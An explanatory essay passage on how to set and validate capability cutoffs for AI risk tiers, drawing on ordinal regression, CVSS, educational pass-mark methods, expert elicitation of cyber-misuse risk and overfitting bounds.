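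Trying every combination of cutoffs becomes impossible when there are many cases and tiers. Yamasaki and Tanaka's photographs of faces fall into as many as 55 age classes, which requires placing 54 cutoffs among tens of thousands of images. Yamasaki therefore used a dynamic-programming algorithm that Lin and Li developed in 2006, which solves a large problem by building on the answers to smaller ones.

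The algorithm goes through the models from the lowest score to the highest and keeps one running total for each tier. The total for tier k is the smallest possible loss over the models processed so far if the current model goes into tier k. Because a higher score can never mean a lower tier, the previous model must be in tier k or below. The new total is the smallest previous total among those tiers, plus the penalty for putting the current model in tier k.

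| Score | Correct tier | Lowest total if placed in tier 1 | In tier 2 | In tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 38 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 57 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 63 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 70 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 74 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 85 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

The model at 42 belongs in tier 1. If the algorithm puts it there, the model at 38 must be in tier 1 too, where the total was 1. The correct placement adds no penalty, so the new total is 1 + 0 = 1. If the algorithm puts the model at 42 in tier 2, the model at 38 can be in tier 1 or 2, and the smaller total is 0. The misplacement adds a penalty of 1, so the new total is 0 + 1 = 1.

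The smallest possible loss, given in the last row, is 2, so the empirical risk is 2/12. To find the cutoffs, the algorithm works back up the table from the model at 85, which goes in tier 3. For the model at 74, tiers 2 and 3 tie with a total of 2, and the published version of the algorithm takes the lower tier. The upper cutoff is therefore 79.5, the midpoint between 74 and 85. The tier next changes at the model at 42, where tiers 1 and 2 tie. The algorithm again takes the lower tier, which puts the lower cutoff at 46.

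### Fitting each cutoff separately

Yamasaki and Tanaka proposed finding each cutoff independently of the others. Let R_k(t) be the empirical risk if every model below t went into tier k and every other model into tier k+1, with no other tiers in use. As long as the cutoffs are in order, the empirical risk of the whole set is

$$R_1(t_1) + \sum_{k=2}^{K-1} \big[\, R_k(t_k) - R_k(+\infty) \,\big]$$

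Each subtracted term, R_k(+∞), is the risk of putting every model in tier k, so it doesn't depend on the cutoffs. Minimizing each R_k(t_k) therefore minimizes the whole expression. With cutoffs at 35.5 and 66.5 in the twelve-model example, R₁ is 3/12, R₂ is 6/12 and the one subtracted term is 7/12, which leaves 2/12.

Under the absolute loss, a person can find each cutoff by hand with a tally. For the lower cutoff, the tally starts at zero and, going up from the lowest-scoring model, falls by 1 for each model that belongs in tier 1 and rises by 1 for each that belongs in a higher tier. It falls to −4 after the model at 33, rises to −3 after the one at 38, returns to −4 after the one at 42 and then climbs. The cutoff fits best where the tally is lowest, so 35.5 and 46 are equally good. For the upper cutoff, the tally falls by 1 for each model in tiers 1 and 2 and rises by 1 for each in tier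 3. It reaches its minimum of −9 after the model at 63 and again after the one at 74, so 66.5 and 79.5 are equally good.

When there is a tie, the published algorithm takes the lowest cutoff. It returns 35.5 and 66.5, while the dynamic-programming algorithm returns 46 and 79.5 from the same data. Both pairs are optimal, as are the other two combinations of these cutoffs. The lower pair places the models that scored 42 and 74 one tier too high, while the higher pair places the models that scored 38 and 70 one tier too low. A new model that scored 40 would be in tier 2 under the lower pair and tier 1 under the higher pair, only because the algorithms break ties differently.

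The data cannot determine which optimal pair to use, because the absolute loss penalizes over-classification and under-classification equally. If it penalized under-classification even slightly more, 35.5 and 66.5 would be the only optimal pair among the candidates. Using midpoints is also just a convention, since setting the lower cutoff at 34 gives the same empirical risk as setting it at 35.5 or 38.

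### Why the cutoffs stay in order

Fitting cutoffs separately could go wrong if the lower one ended up above the upper one. Yamasaki and Tanaka proved that this cannot happen with their algorithm when the task loss is convex, which means that for every correct tier l,

$$\ell(k,l) - 2\,\ell(k+1,l) + \ell(k+2,l) \ge 0$$

Each step up in the assigned tier must add at least as much to the penalty as the step before it. The absolute and squared losses meet this condition, but the zero-one loss does not. If a model belongs in tier 1, assigning it to tier 2 raises the penalty from 0 to 1, but assigning it to tier 3 leaves the penalty at 1.

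The proof starts with two neighbouring cutoffs in the wrong order and swaps them. The swap changes the total loss only through the models between the two cutoffs, and because the loss is convex, the swap never increases the total. If the total falls, the original cutoffs were not the best ones. If it stays the same, the rule of taking the lowest cutoff in a tie would already have prevented the wrong order.

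For the absolute loss, there is a simpler explanation. Each cutoff corresponds to a yes-or-no question about a model, such as whether it belongs above tier 1. Any model that belongs above tier 2 also belongs above tier 1. Moving from the lower question to the upper one therefore changes some answers from yes to no but none from no to yes, which can raise the best cutoff but never lower it.

Under the zero-one loss, the position of each cutoff depends only on models from the tiers on either side of it, so cutoffs fitted separately can end up in the wrong order. In an invented example, six models score 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and belong in tiers 1, 2, 3, 1, 1 and 3. Fitting the cutoffs separately puts the lower one at 55 and the upper one at 25. The labelling rule, which counts how many cutoffs a score reaches, then puts four of the six models in the wrong tier, although cutoffs in the right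 order could have limited the mistakes to two. Chu and Keerthi found the same problem when learning boundaries from neighbouring tiers. The dynamic-programming algorithm avoids it by considering only cutoffs that are in order.

Yamasaki and Tanaka designed their method to be fast by letting a computer work on all the cutoffs at the same time. They tested it on three collections of face photographs, with 55,013, 159,402 and 164,418 images, and recalculated the cutoffs after each of 100 rounds of training. Calculating the cutoffs took a total of 81, 187 and 130 minutes with dynamic programming, and 18, 24 and 15 minutes with the parallel version of the new method. Training as a whole took 53% to 66% as long with the parallel version. Without parallel processing, the new method was about as slow as dynamic programming.

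Speed doesn't matter for AI risk tiers, where a few dozen labelled cases would be a lot. Separating the cutoffs could be more useful. Under the absolute loss, the lower cutoff depends only on which models belong above tier 1, so it stays the same however experts settle a disagreement about whether a model belongs in tier 2 or tier 3. Under the squared loss, their decision can change the lower cutoff, because a tier 3 model influences it more than a tier 2 model does.

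### Fixing the cutoffs first

It is also possible to choose the cutoffs in advance and then build a score that fits them. Fuchs and Keshet (2022), in *THOR*, did this with neural networks that sort images and recordings. They set the boundaries one unit apart and trained the network to give each case a score inside the interval for its class. For a case in class i, with boundaries b_{i−1} and b_i, the loss is

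$$\max(0,\; \gamma + b_{i-1} - a) + \max(0,\; \gamma - b_i + a)$$

The margin γ keeps scores away from the boundaries during training. The network is trained on pairs of cases from neighbouring classes, and the loss adds up this penalty for both cases. Fuchs and Keshet found that a margin of 0.5 worked best. Because each interval is one unit wide, this margin leaves only the midpoint free of penalty, and the penalty equals the distance between the score and the midpoint. At that setting, THOR trains the network to predict one number for each class, with the numbers evenly spaced.

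Fuchs and Keshet compared THOR with three other methods on five tasks, using three network designs. One task was grading photographs of the retina into five levels of diabetic eye disease. This is more like sorting AI models into risk tiers than estimating ages is. The researchers drew 400 images from each level for training and validation. With one of the network designs, THOR graded 46% of the test images correctly and was off by 0.71 levels on average. The next best average error was 0.97.

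Which method does better depends on how one counts mistakes. On photographs sorted by decade, with the same network design, a rival method called CNN-POR was right more often than THOR (54% of the time against 49%), so it does better under the zero-one loss. But its average error was larger (0.85 decades against 0.72), so THOR does better under the absolute loss. Fuchs and Keshet argue for using the average error, since mistaking a 30-year-old for a 32-year-old hardly matters. That argument is weaker for AI risk tiers, because there are only a few and a mistake of one tier already changes the safeguards.

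They also write that THOR always had the lowest average error in these comparisons, but in their own results it came second in two of the fifteen. In many of the others, at least one rival method had an accuracy of exactly 20% and an average error of 1.2 classes, the same as always guessing the middle of five equally common classes. These rivals had apparently learned nothing, so beating them is little evidence that THOR works well.

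In preliminary experiments, THOR did worse when it learned the boundaries along with the score. Fuchs and Keshet could not explain this, and it may be specific to their setup. They did not test fitting cutoffs to a finished score, so the result does not show that this method works badly.

A score that fits its tiers too well can lose information. *Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression* analyses an idealised network that has fixed cutoffs and can represent each case in any way. If training penalises large values, the best solution gives all cases in a tier the same representation, and therefore the same score. Such a score could not show whether a model is near the top of its tier.

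### The severity scale for software vulnerabilities

The same reverse design appears in computer security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and its ratings fall into bands from low to critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists 4.0 and 7.0 as boundaries in both versions 2 and 3 of the scale.

When experts designed version 4.0, they kept the version 3 bands and built a new score to fit them, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system. Each vulnerability is rated on several metrics, such as whether an attack can come over a network or requires physical access. These ratings can combine in about 15 million ways, too many to judge one by one, so the designers grouped the combinations into 270 sets. Experts compared the sets in pairs and said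 which was more severe. The Elo algorithm, which ranks chess players from their game results, turned these comparisons into a single order.

The designers then asked the working group where in this order to put the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical. Five of the more than thirty members responded, and the designers averaged their answers. They then assigned the sets in each band to the scores available in that band. Critical covers 9.0 to 10.0 and has eleven possible scores, while high covers 7.0 to 8.9 and has twenty. Within a band, sets with similar Elo results share a score. A small adjustment ensures that changing any metric changes the score by at least 0.1.

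The designers therefore inherited the cutoff of 9.0 and adjusted the vulnerabilities' scores to fit it. As a result, a company with a rule to fix critical flaws immediately can keep that rule when the scale changes. AI developers replace their tests even more often, so a fixed cutoff on a rebuilt scale would spare them from rewriting their frameworks each time.

The drawback is that the standard can change while the number stays the same. If the five members had marked the critical boundary lower in the order, more flaws would have been rated critical with the cutoff still at 9.0. The designers also fitted the CVSS score to its cutoffs without minimising a loss on labelled cases, so the method provides no error rate. FIRST warns that the basic score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Similarly, a capability score does not measure the danger from an AI model.

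Building such a scale for AI would be harder because nobody can list every possible description of an AI model in advance, as the CVSS designers could for vulnerabilities. A model's relevant abilities are partly unknown until someone tests for them.

### What fitting adds to a policy

Fitted cutoffs are reproducible if a company publishes its labelled cases, task loss and rule for ties, because anyone can then repeat the calculation. The rule for ties is needed because two correct algorithms gave different answers for the twelve models. Outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgements behind Anthropic's biological weapons tiers.

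The choice of loss is a value judgement, and stating it also makes the company's priorities public. A developer that counts under-classification as five times worse than over-classification has made a more specific commitment than one that says only that it takes a cautious approach. Critics can dispute the number and recalculate the cutoffs with a different one.

The error rate is useful even when it is high. THOR's grades for eye disease were wrong more than half the time, and a clinic considering it would know this beforehand. An AI developer whose fitted cutoffs misplaced two models out of twelve could identify those two and investigate whether the test, the labels or the cutoffs were at fault. The error rate is only useful if people trust the labels, and it is usually too low if it is measured on the cases used for fitting. Yamasaki and Tanaka set aside a tenth of their photographs to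 check their cutoffs, but a developer with twelve models who did the same would have only about one model to check against.

A company can also choose its cutoffs by policy and measure their errors on the same labelled cases. Cutoffs at 40 and 70 would put the models scoring 38, 42 and 74 in the wrong tier, for an empirical risk of 3/12, compared with 2/12 for the fitted cutoffs. If the company had good reasons for choosing 40 and 70, one more misplaced model would hardly be enough to abandon them.

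## Deriving cutoffs from expert judgement and risk models

For the worst harms, developers have almost no labelled cases to fit a cutoff to, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the size that safety frameworks describe. Companies that set cutoffs by policy lack the same evidence, so both approaches depend on judgement. To fit a cutoff, experts judge which tier each labelled case belongs in and the developer judges how bad each mistake would be, whereas a company or regulator setting a cutoff by policy judges directly where it should go.

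Educational testers have systematically collected judgements like these for decades. AI researchers have recently begun asking experts how much harm models of different ability would enable. Once someone has decided how much harm to tolerate, the cutoff can be calculated from these estimates.

### Where labels could come from

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from early 2025, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

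An incident like this shows that a model can do at least that much. A lack of incidents is much weaker evidence, because the model may have had good safeguards or nobody may have tried to misuse it. Incident records can therefore show that a company rated a model too low, but they rarely confirm that a model belongs in a low tier, and fitting cutoffs to data requires both kinds of evidence.

Another source of evidence is the uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without help from an AI model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, consider uplift studies and red-teaming the most comprehensive evidence available. But both are expensive, and the results apply only to the model tested, which is soon replaced. For most models, researchers therefore have to rely on expert opinion.

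### Three ways to set a pass mark

William Angoff, a specialist in test design, described one of the best-known methods for setting a pass mark in 1971. Each expert on a panel imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of an expert's probabilities is the candidate's expected score, and the average of these scores across the panel becomes the pass mark. Panels often revise their estimates after discussing them.

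For an AI test, the candidate would be a model that only just belongs in the High tier. Suppose the test has five tasks, and an expert thinks such a model would solve them with probabilities of 95%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 15%. These add up to an expected score of 2.9 out of 5, so this expert would set the cutoff at 58%.

The bookmark method, in use since the 1990s, requires fewer decisions from each expert. The organisers order the questions from easiest to hardest, using past test-takers' results. Each expert then bookmarks the first question that the borderline candidate would have less than a preset chance, often two in three, of answering correctly. The expert's cutoff is the score at which a candidate has exactly that chance on the last question before the bookmark, and the panel usually takes the median. If five experts bookmark tasks 6, 7, 7, 8 and 10, the median is task 7, so a model reaches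 the cutoff when it has a two-in-three chance of solving task 6. Someone still has to choose the preset chance, as in Irregular's procedure for reading a capability level off a curve.

In the contrasting-groups method, experts judge real candidates. Teachers sort pupils they know well into those who have mastered the subject and those who have not, without looking at their test scores. The organisers then set the pass mark where it best separates the two groups' scores, for example where it misplaces the fewest pupils. The result is a fitted cutoff, with the teachers' judgements as the labels. The correct tiers for the twelve invented models in the previous section could likewise have come from experts who had worked with each model.

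The Angoff and bookmark methods carry over to AI only partly, because both require judges to imagine a borderline candidate. Teachers can do this because they have met many pupils who barely passed, but few experts, if any, have worked with a model that barely reached Critical.

The contrasting-groups method avoids this problem, but its expert labels may partly reflect the benchmark scores themselves. Companies usually publish these scores when they release a model, so experts who know the model well have probably seen them. A cutoff fitted to such labels would appear more accurate than it is.

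### Are such cutoffs arbitrary?

In *Standards and Criteria* (1978), the educational statistician Gene Glass argued that every known method of setting a pass mark was either openly arbitrary or started from arbitrary premises. Different methods gave different pass marks for the same test, and nobody could show that reaching the mark caused pupils to do well later in life. He thought it safer to ask whether performance was rising or falling than to set a pass mark.

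James Popham, another testing specialist, replied that "arbitrary" can describe either a choice made on a whim or one that a judge makes at their own discretion after considering the reasons. He thought pass marks were arbitrary only in the second sense. Other defenders pointed out that schools have to decide which pupils are ready to move on anyway.

The same is true of AI developers, who can't decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards just by knowing that it is more capable than the last one. But Popham's reply only partly answers Glass's objection. It doesn't help much that a panel chose its cutoff carefully if a second, equally careful panel would have set it 20 points higher.

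The United States has had a long official dispute about this. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils across the country and reports how many reach the levels Basic, Proficient and Advanced. According to NCES, the federal education statistics office, a governing board sets the levels based on the judgements of a panel of teachers, education specialists and members of the public. The board first set them for the 1992 mathematics and reading tests.

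Independent evaluators raised numerous concerns, including that the written descriptions of the levels did not accurately represent the tests. In 1994 Congress ruled that the levels could be used only on a trial basis until the head of NCES found, based on an evaluation, that they were "reasonable, valid, and informative to the public". *The Status of Achievement Levels* explains that the law also required every NAEP report to state the trial status clearly.

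More than two decades later, the levels were still in use on a trial basis, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017). The government commissioned the evaluation to help decide whether the trial could end. The evaluation described even a carefully controlled procedure for setting levels as "a subjective process that relies on the judgments of trained experts". The National Assessment Governing Board welcomed the evaluation as confirming the value of the levels, and revised its policy in response to several of the recommendations (NAESP's *National Assessment Governing Board Updates NAEP Achievement Levels*). Yet the board's *Achievement Levels Work Plan*, written after the evaluation, still aimed to gather enough evidence to end the trial.

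AI developers and regulators could copy NAEP's trial status by marking each cutoff as provisional and stating what an independent evaluation would have to find before removing that label. The long wait is harder to accept for AI, because a badly placed cutoff can leave a dangerous model without safeguards, whereas a badly placed NAEP level misleads people who read the results.

### What a hacking score means for an attacker

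NAEP panels judge what pupils at a given level should know, whereas experts estimating risk must judge what would happen if a model with a given score were available. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle's difficulty rating is the time the fastest human team took to solve it. AI models that fail puzzles with shorter times rarely solve those with longer ones, so the hardest puzzle a model can solve is a reasonable summary of its result.

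The researchers considered a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large US company, installs malware on its systems, and then steals data or demands a ransom. They asked experts about only one step, creating and deploying the malware. In another study, professional forecasters had given the group a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI. The experts estimated the chance if the group had full access to a model that could solve a particular puzzle but nothing harder. They did this for five puzzles of increasing difficulty.

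Eleven of the twenty experts invited accepted. Two could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers then discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. The experts worked in two groups, writing down a first estimate, discussing it within their group and then giving a final one.

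The published answers give these averages for the final estimates:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human time | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

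Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% with a model that solves the whole benchmark. The last three rows contain answers from only five experts. For the hardest puzzle, the three in group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in group B both answered 38%.

Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves difficult puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought a puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware involves many connected problems. They also thought few criminals know how to use a model well. The disagreement was about what the benchmark measures, and the researchers conclude that more puzzles of this type won't resolve it. They recommend tests that are closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies.

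This disagreement has a large effect on the cutoff. Suppose a regulator required strict safeguards once a model raises the chance of success at this step to 50%. If we draw straight lines between the averages in the table, the cutoff for group A would be a puzzle that takes the best humans about 190 minutes. For all the experts together, it would be about 260 minutes. Group B's estimates would give no cutoff, because they put the chance at only 38% even for the hardest of the five puzzles.

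The agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts talked to each other before giving their final answers. One expert in group B lowered the estimated chance for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after the discussion. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. But two experts in group A gave lower estimates for Unbreakable than for the supposedly easier Network Tools, and one of them explained that Unbreakable was more tedious than creative. The time a puzzle takes is therefore only a rough guide to how useful the skill would be to a criminal.

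### From one step to yearly harm

The chance of creating malware still does not measure harm. Murray and colleagues published a fuller, six-step method in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

1. Choose scenarios. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack, and selected nine combinations, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
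2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The probability is itself a product of the probabilities of the separate steps in an attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without useful AI, from incident data and case studies.
4. Choose indicators of a model's ability. The researchers used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them.
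5. Have experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates. A computer draws a value for each quantity from one expert's range of plausible values, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts.

In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$H = N \times a \times p \times D$$

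where H is the expected yearly harm, N the number of attackers, a the attempts per attacker, p the probability of success and D the damage per successful attack.

The experts' task is much bigger than in the Cybench workshop. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten quantities at each of five difficulty levels. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part.

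Those nine experts gave estimates for only that one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five simulated experts, each based on a different description of a cybersecurity specialist. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The researchers could compare human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies the quantities, so these gaps compound, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. The results for eight of the nine scenarios therefore depend heavily on whether the experts are human or simulated, though the comparison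 doesn't show who was right.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of 2025 increased the expected harm. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, harm fell when attackers used AI. The researchers trace this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. The simulated experts' ranges were also narrower than those estimated for a world without AI, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. This second cause is a flaw in the procedure, unrelated to the danger from AI. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

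Murray and colleagues tested whether human reviewers pay attention. They sent one expert twelve probabilities from a scenario, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors, but the test involved only one reviewer and can't reveal mistakes that the whole field shares.

### From a harm limit to a cutoff

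Once there is an estimate of harm for each level of ability, a risk threshold determines the cutoff. The following numbers are invented. They describe one type of attack, with test tasks at four levels of difficulty:

| Hardest level the model can solve | Attackers | Attempts per attacker | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 2% | $1 million | $40 million |
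| 2 | 100 | 20 | 3% | $1 million | $60 million |
| 3 | 120 | 25 | 4% | $1 million | $120 million |
| 4 | 150 | 25 | 8% | $1 million | $300 million |

Suppose a regulator tolerates at most $100 million a year. Harm passes this limit somewhere between level 2 and level 3. If it grows steadily between the two, the cutoff is

$$2 + \frac{100 - 60}{120 - 60} \approx 2.67$$

A model that can solve only level 2 tasks is below the cutoff, and one that can solve level 3 tasks is above it.

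The regulator's value judgement is now a single number that anyone can see and dispute. Critics who find the $100 million limit too strict can propose $150 million, which would move the cutoff to 3.17. Those who accept the limit can still argue that the experts overestimated the number of attackers.

The limit should state whether it applies to total harm or only to the harm that AI adds. If attackers without AI would cause $35 million of damage, a limit of $100 million on added harm allows a total of $135 million, and the cutoff moves to 3.08. A model that can solve only level 3 tasks would then be in the lower tier. A regulator who sets one limit for all cyberattacks also has to divide it among the scenarios. If this type of attack accounts for a fifth of the total harm, an overall limit of $500 million becomes $100 million here.

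The estimates assume that attackers have full access to the model, so they can also be used to work out how effective safeguards need to be. At level 4, AI adds $265 million to the $35 million in harm that attackers would cause without it. Safeguards would have to prevent about three quarters of the added harm to bring the total down from $300 million to $100 million. Stelling and colleagues want companies to set safeguard targets of this kind.

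### How the experts' errors reach the cutoff

The cutoff is only as accurate as the harm estimates in the table. Suppose the true harm is double the estimate at every level, which makes it $80 million, $120 million, $240 million and $600 million for levels 1 to 4. The limit of $100 million is then halfway between levels 1 and 2, so the correct cutoff is 1.5. A company that used 2.67 would place models that can solve level 2 tasks in too low a tier.

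An error of this size is easy to make. If an attack has eight steps and the true probability of success at each is 1.1 times what the experts believe, the whole attack is more than twice as likely to succeed as they estimate. The gap between human and simulated experts was even larger. If the true harm were ten times the estimate, even level 1 would be over the limit, and if it were a tenth of the estimate, no level would reach the limit.

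Expected harm also doesn't always rise with ability. In the ransomware scenario, simulated experts sometimes estimated less harm from a model that could solve harder tasks. If the harms at the four levels were $40 million, $110 million, $90 million and $300 million, they would cross a $100 million limit three times, twice going up and once going down. Under the labelling rule, a higher score can't lead to a lower tier, so someone would have to pick one crossing as the cutoff. Picking the lowest would be cautious, but it might put safeguards on models that don't need them.

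A limit on expected harm also treats regular losses and rare catastrophes the same. An expected harm of $100 million a year can mean a loss of about that size every year, or a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $100 billion. A society could absorb the first much more easily. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates total harm when a few extreme events account for most of it, and they recommend modelling such events separately. A regulator could then set a second limit, on the yearly probability of a very large loss, and use the lower of the two resulting cutoffs.

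### Replacing the cutoff with a probability

Jackson and colleagues criticise the companies' cyber thresholds for treating a model as risky above a fixed line and safe below it. They want thresholds to include probabilities, which they propose calculating with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain factors, with arrows showing which factors influence others and numbers showing how strongly. Murray and colleagues used one to combine their estimates of attackers, attempts and damage.

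The proposal from January 2026 uses phishing as its example. The factors in its network include how credible the messages are, who the attackers are and how often defences detect an attack. The final factor is the level of risk, with states such as Low, Medium, High and Intolerable. New evidence about one factor changes the probabilities of all the factors connected to it. Test scores, incident reports and expert opinions can all be used in the same calculation, which is useful when each is weak evidence on its own.

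A small invented network shows how this works. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a new model can write phishing emails as well as an expert. If it can, the chance that the risk is Intolerable is 20%, and if it can't, the chance is 5%. The overall chance is

$$0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.11$$

or 11%. Red-teaming then raises the 40% to 90%, and the chance that the risk is Intolerable rises to 18.5%.

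The company still has to decide whether to add safeguards. If its cutoff is 10%, it should have acted before the red-teaming, whereas a cutoff of 20% means it need not act yet. With the network, the company sets a cutoff on a probability instead of a test score. The probability is closer to what people care about, but the cutoff is no easier to choose. Someone must also define Intolerable, and Jackson and colleagues accept that this is a question for society that can't be answered with statistics.

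They also acknowledge that nobody has a dataset of intolerable risks to check such a network against. One substitute they suggest is to feed the network the data available before a real incident and see whether it would have predicted the incident. Murray and colleagues propose a similar check for their method. If the estimates imply a tenfold rise in yearly damage but the damage figures do not change, the estimates need a review.

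Both checks can work for phishing and ransomware, which cause losses every year. We would learn very little from them about novel biological weapons. If the yearly chance of an attack were 1%, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none in ten years, and if it were 5%, the chance would still be 60%. A decade without an attack would barely help a regulator tell a 1% yearly risk from a 5% one.

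## Overfitting when labelled cases are few

Some kinds of harm are common enough to supply labelled cases, but a developer will still have only a few. A fitted cutoff overfits when its position reflects quirks of those cases that new models won't share. It then makes few mistakes on the old cases and many on the new ones. Even a single cutoff can overfit when it is fitted to a dozen cases, although people usually associate overfitting with systems that have millions of adjustable numbers.

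Suppose four models have different scores, and someone assigns each of them to tier 1 or tier 2 by tossing a coin. The score then contains no information about the tier, and any cutoff will misplace half of all new models on average. The four tosses have 16 equally likely outcomes. In five of these, a single cutoff sorts all four models perfectly. In nine, the best cutoff misplaces one model, and in two it misplaces two. On average, the best cutoff misplaces about 20% of the four models. A developer who saw only that figure would think the cutoff was fairly good.

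### A worst-case guarantee

With K tiers, cutoffs can sort n models with different scores in

$$\binom{n+K-1}{K-1}$$

ways. For twelve models and three tiers this is 14 × 13 / 2 = 91, the number of cutoff pairs in the twelve-model example. The more labellings a developer can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them fits well by luck.

Statisticians can put a limit on this luck. Take the scores as fixed, assume that the labels are independent of each other, and use the zero-one loss. The true risk is the average loss we would expect if the same process labelled models with these scores again. For any one labelling, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²) that the empirical risk and the true risk differ by more than ε. With M labellings, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most M times as large. This step is called a union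 bound. Setting the total to 5% and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40M)}{2n}}$$

For the twelve models, ln(40 × 91) is about 8.20. Dividing by 24 gives 0.342, and taking the square root gives 0.58. The last column of the table uses M = 1, which applies if a company chose its cutoffs before seeing any labels.

| Labelled cases | Possible labellings | Largest gap, fitted cutoffs | Largest gap, cutoffs chosen in advance |
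|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 91 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 501,501 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The fitted cutoffs misplaced two of the twelve models (an empirical risk of 0.17). The bound guarantees only that their true risk is below 0.75, which is higher than the 0.67 risk of picking one of the three tiers at random. The last column shows that most of the gap between the empirical risk and the bound at n = 12 comes from having so few cases. A company that set its cutoffs by policy would also learn very little about their error rate from twelve models.

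This is a worst-case bound, and the real gap is usually smaller. The union bound adds up the 91 probabilities as if the labellings had nothing in common, although many of them differ by a single model. However, the bound also assumes that the models are independent, which errs towards understating the gap. Models from one family share training data and methods, so a test that misleads evaluators about one will probably mislead them about the others. Twelve models from three families may provide little more information than three unrelated models. The bound also treats all mistakes alike, so a guarantee about under-classification alone needs a separate calculation that counts only the models that belong in a higher tier.

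### One changed label

Suppose the experts reconsider the model that scored 70 and move it from tier 3 to tier 2. Yamasaki and Tanaka's algorithm would then raise the upper cutoff from 66.5 to 79.5, although any cutoff above 74 and up to 85 would fit equally well. A new model that scores 72 would now be in tier 2 instead of tier 3.

The two positions had tied before the experts changed their minds, so one label decided between them. The empirical risk fell from 2/12 to 1/12, but the upper cutoff now depends on a single tier 3 model, the one that scored 85. A developer who looked only at the fit would miss this and conclude that the cutoffs had improved. Real lists of labelled cases will probably have the same weakness, because fewer models have reached the highest tier than any other.

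### Evidence from medical tests

Medical researchers often fit a cutoff and estimate its accuracy from the same patients. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* cites 2008 work by Leeflang and colleagues for the finding that this practice can bias the estimates, particularly in small samples, and make a test look better than it is.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the effect for a questionnaire that scores symptoms of depression from 0 to 27. The researchers drew many smaller samples from a large set of participants and fitted a cutoff to each sample. The best cutoff was 8 in the full set, but it ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 people and from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000. Samples of 100 overstated the test's sensitivity, the share of depressed people it detects, by an average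 of 6.4 percentage points, and samples of 1,000 overstated it by 1.8 points. When the researchers used a cutoff of 8 in every sample instead of fitting one, the average accuracy matched that of the full set.

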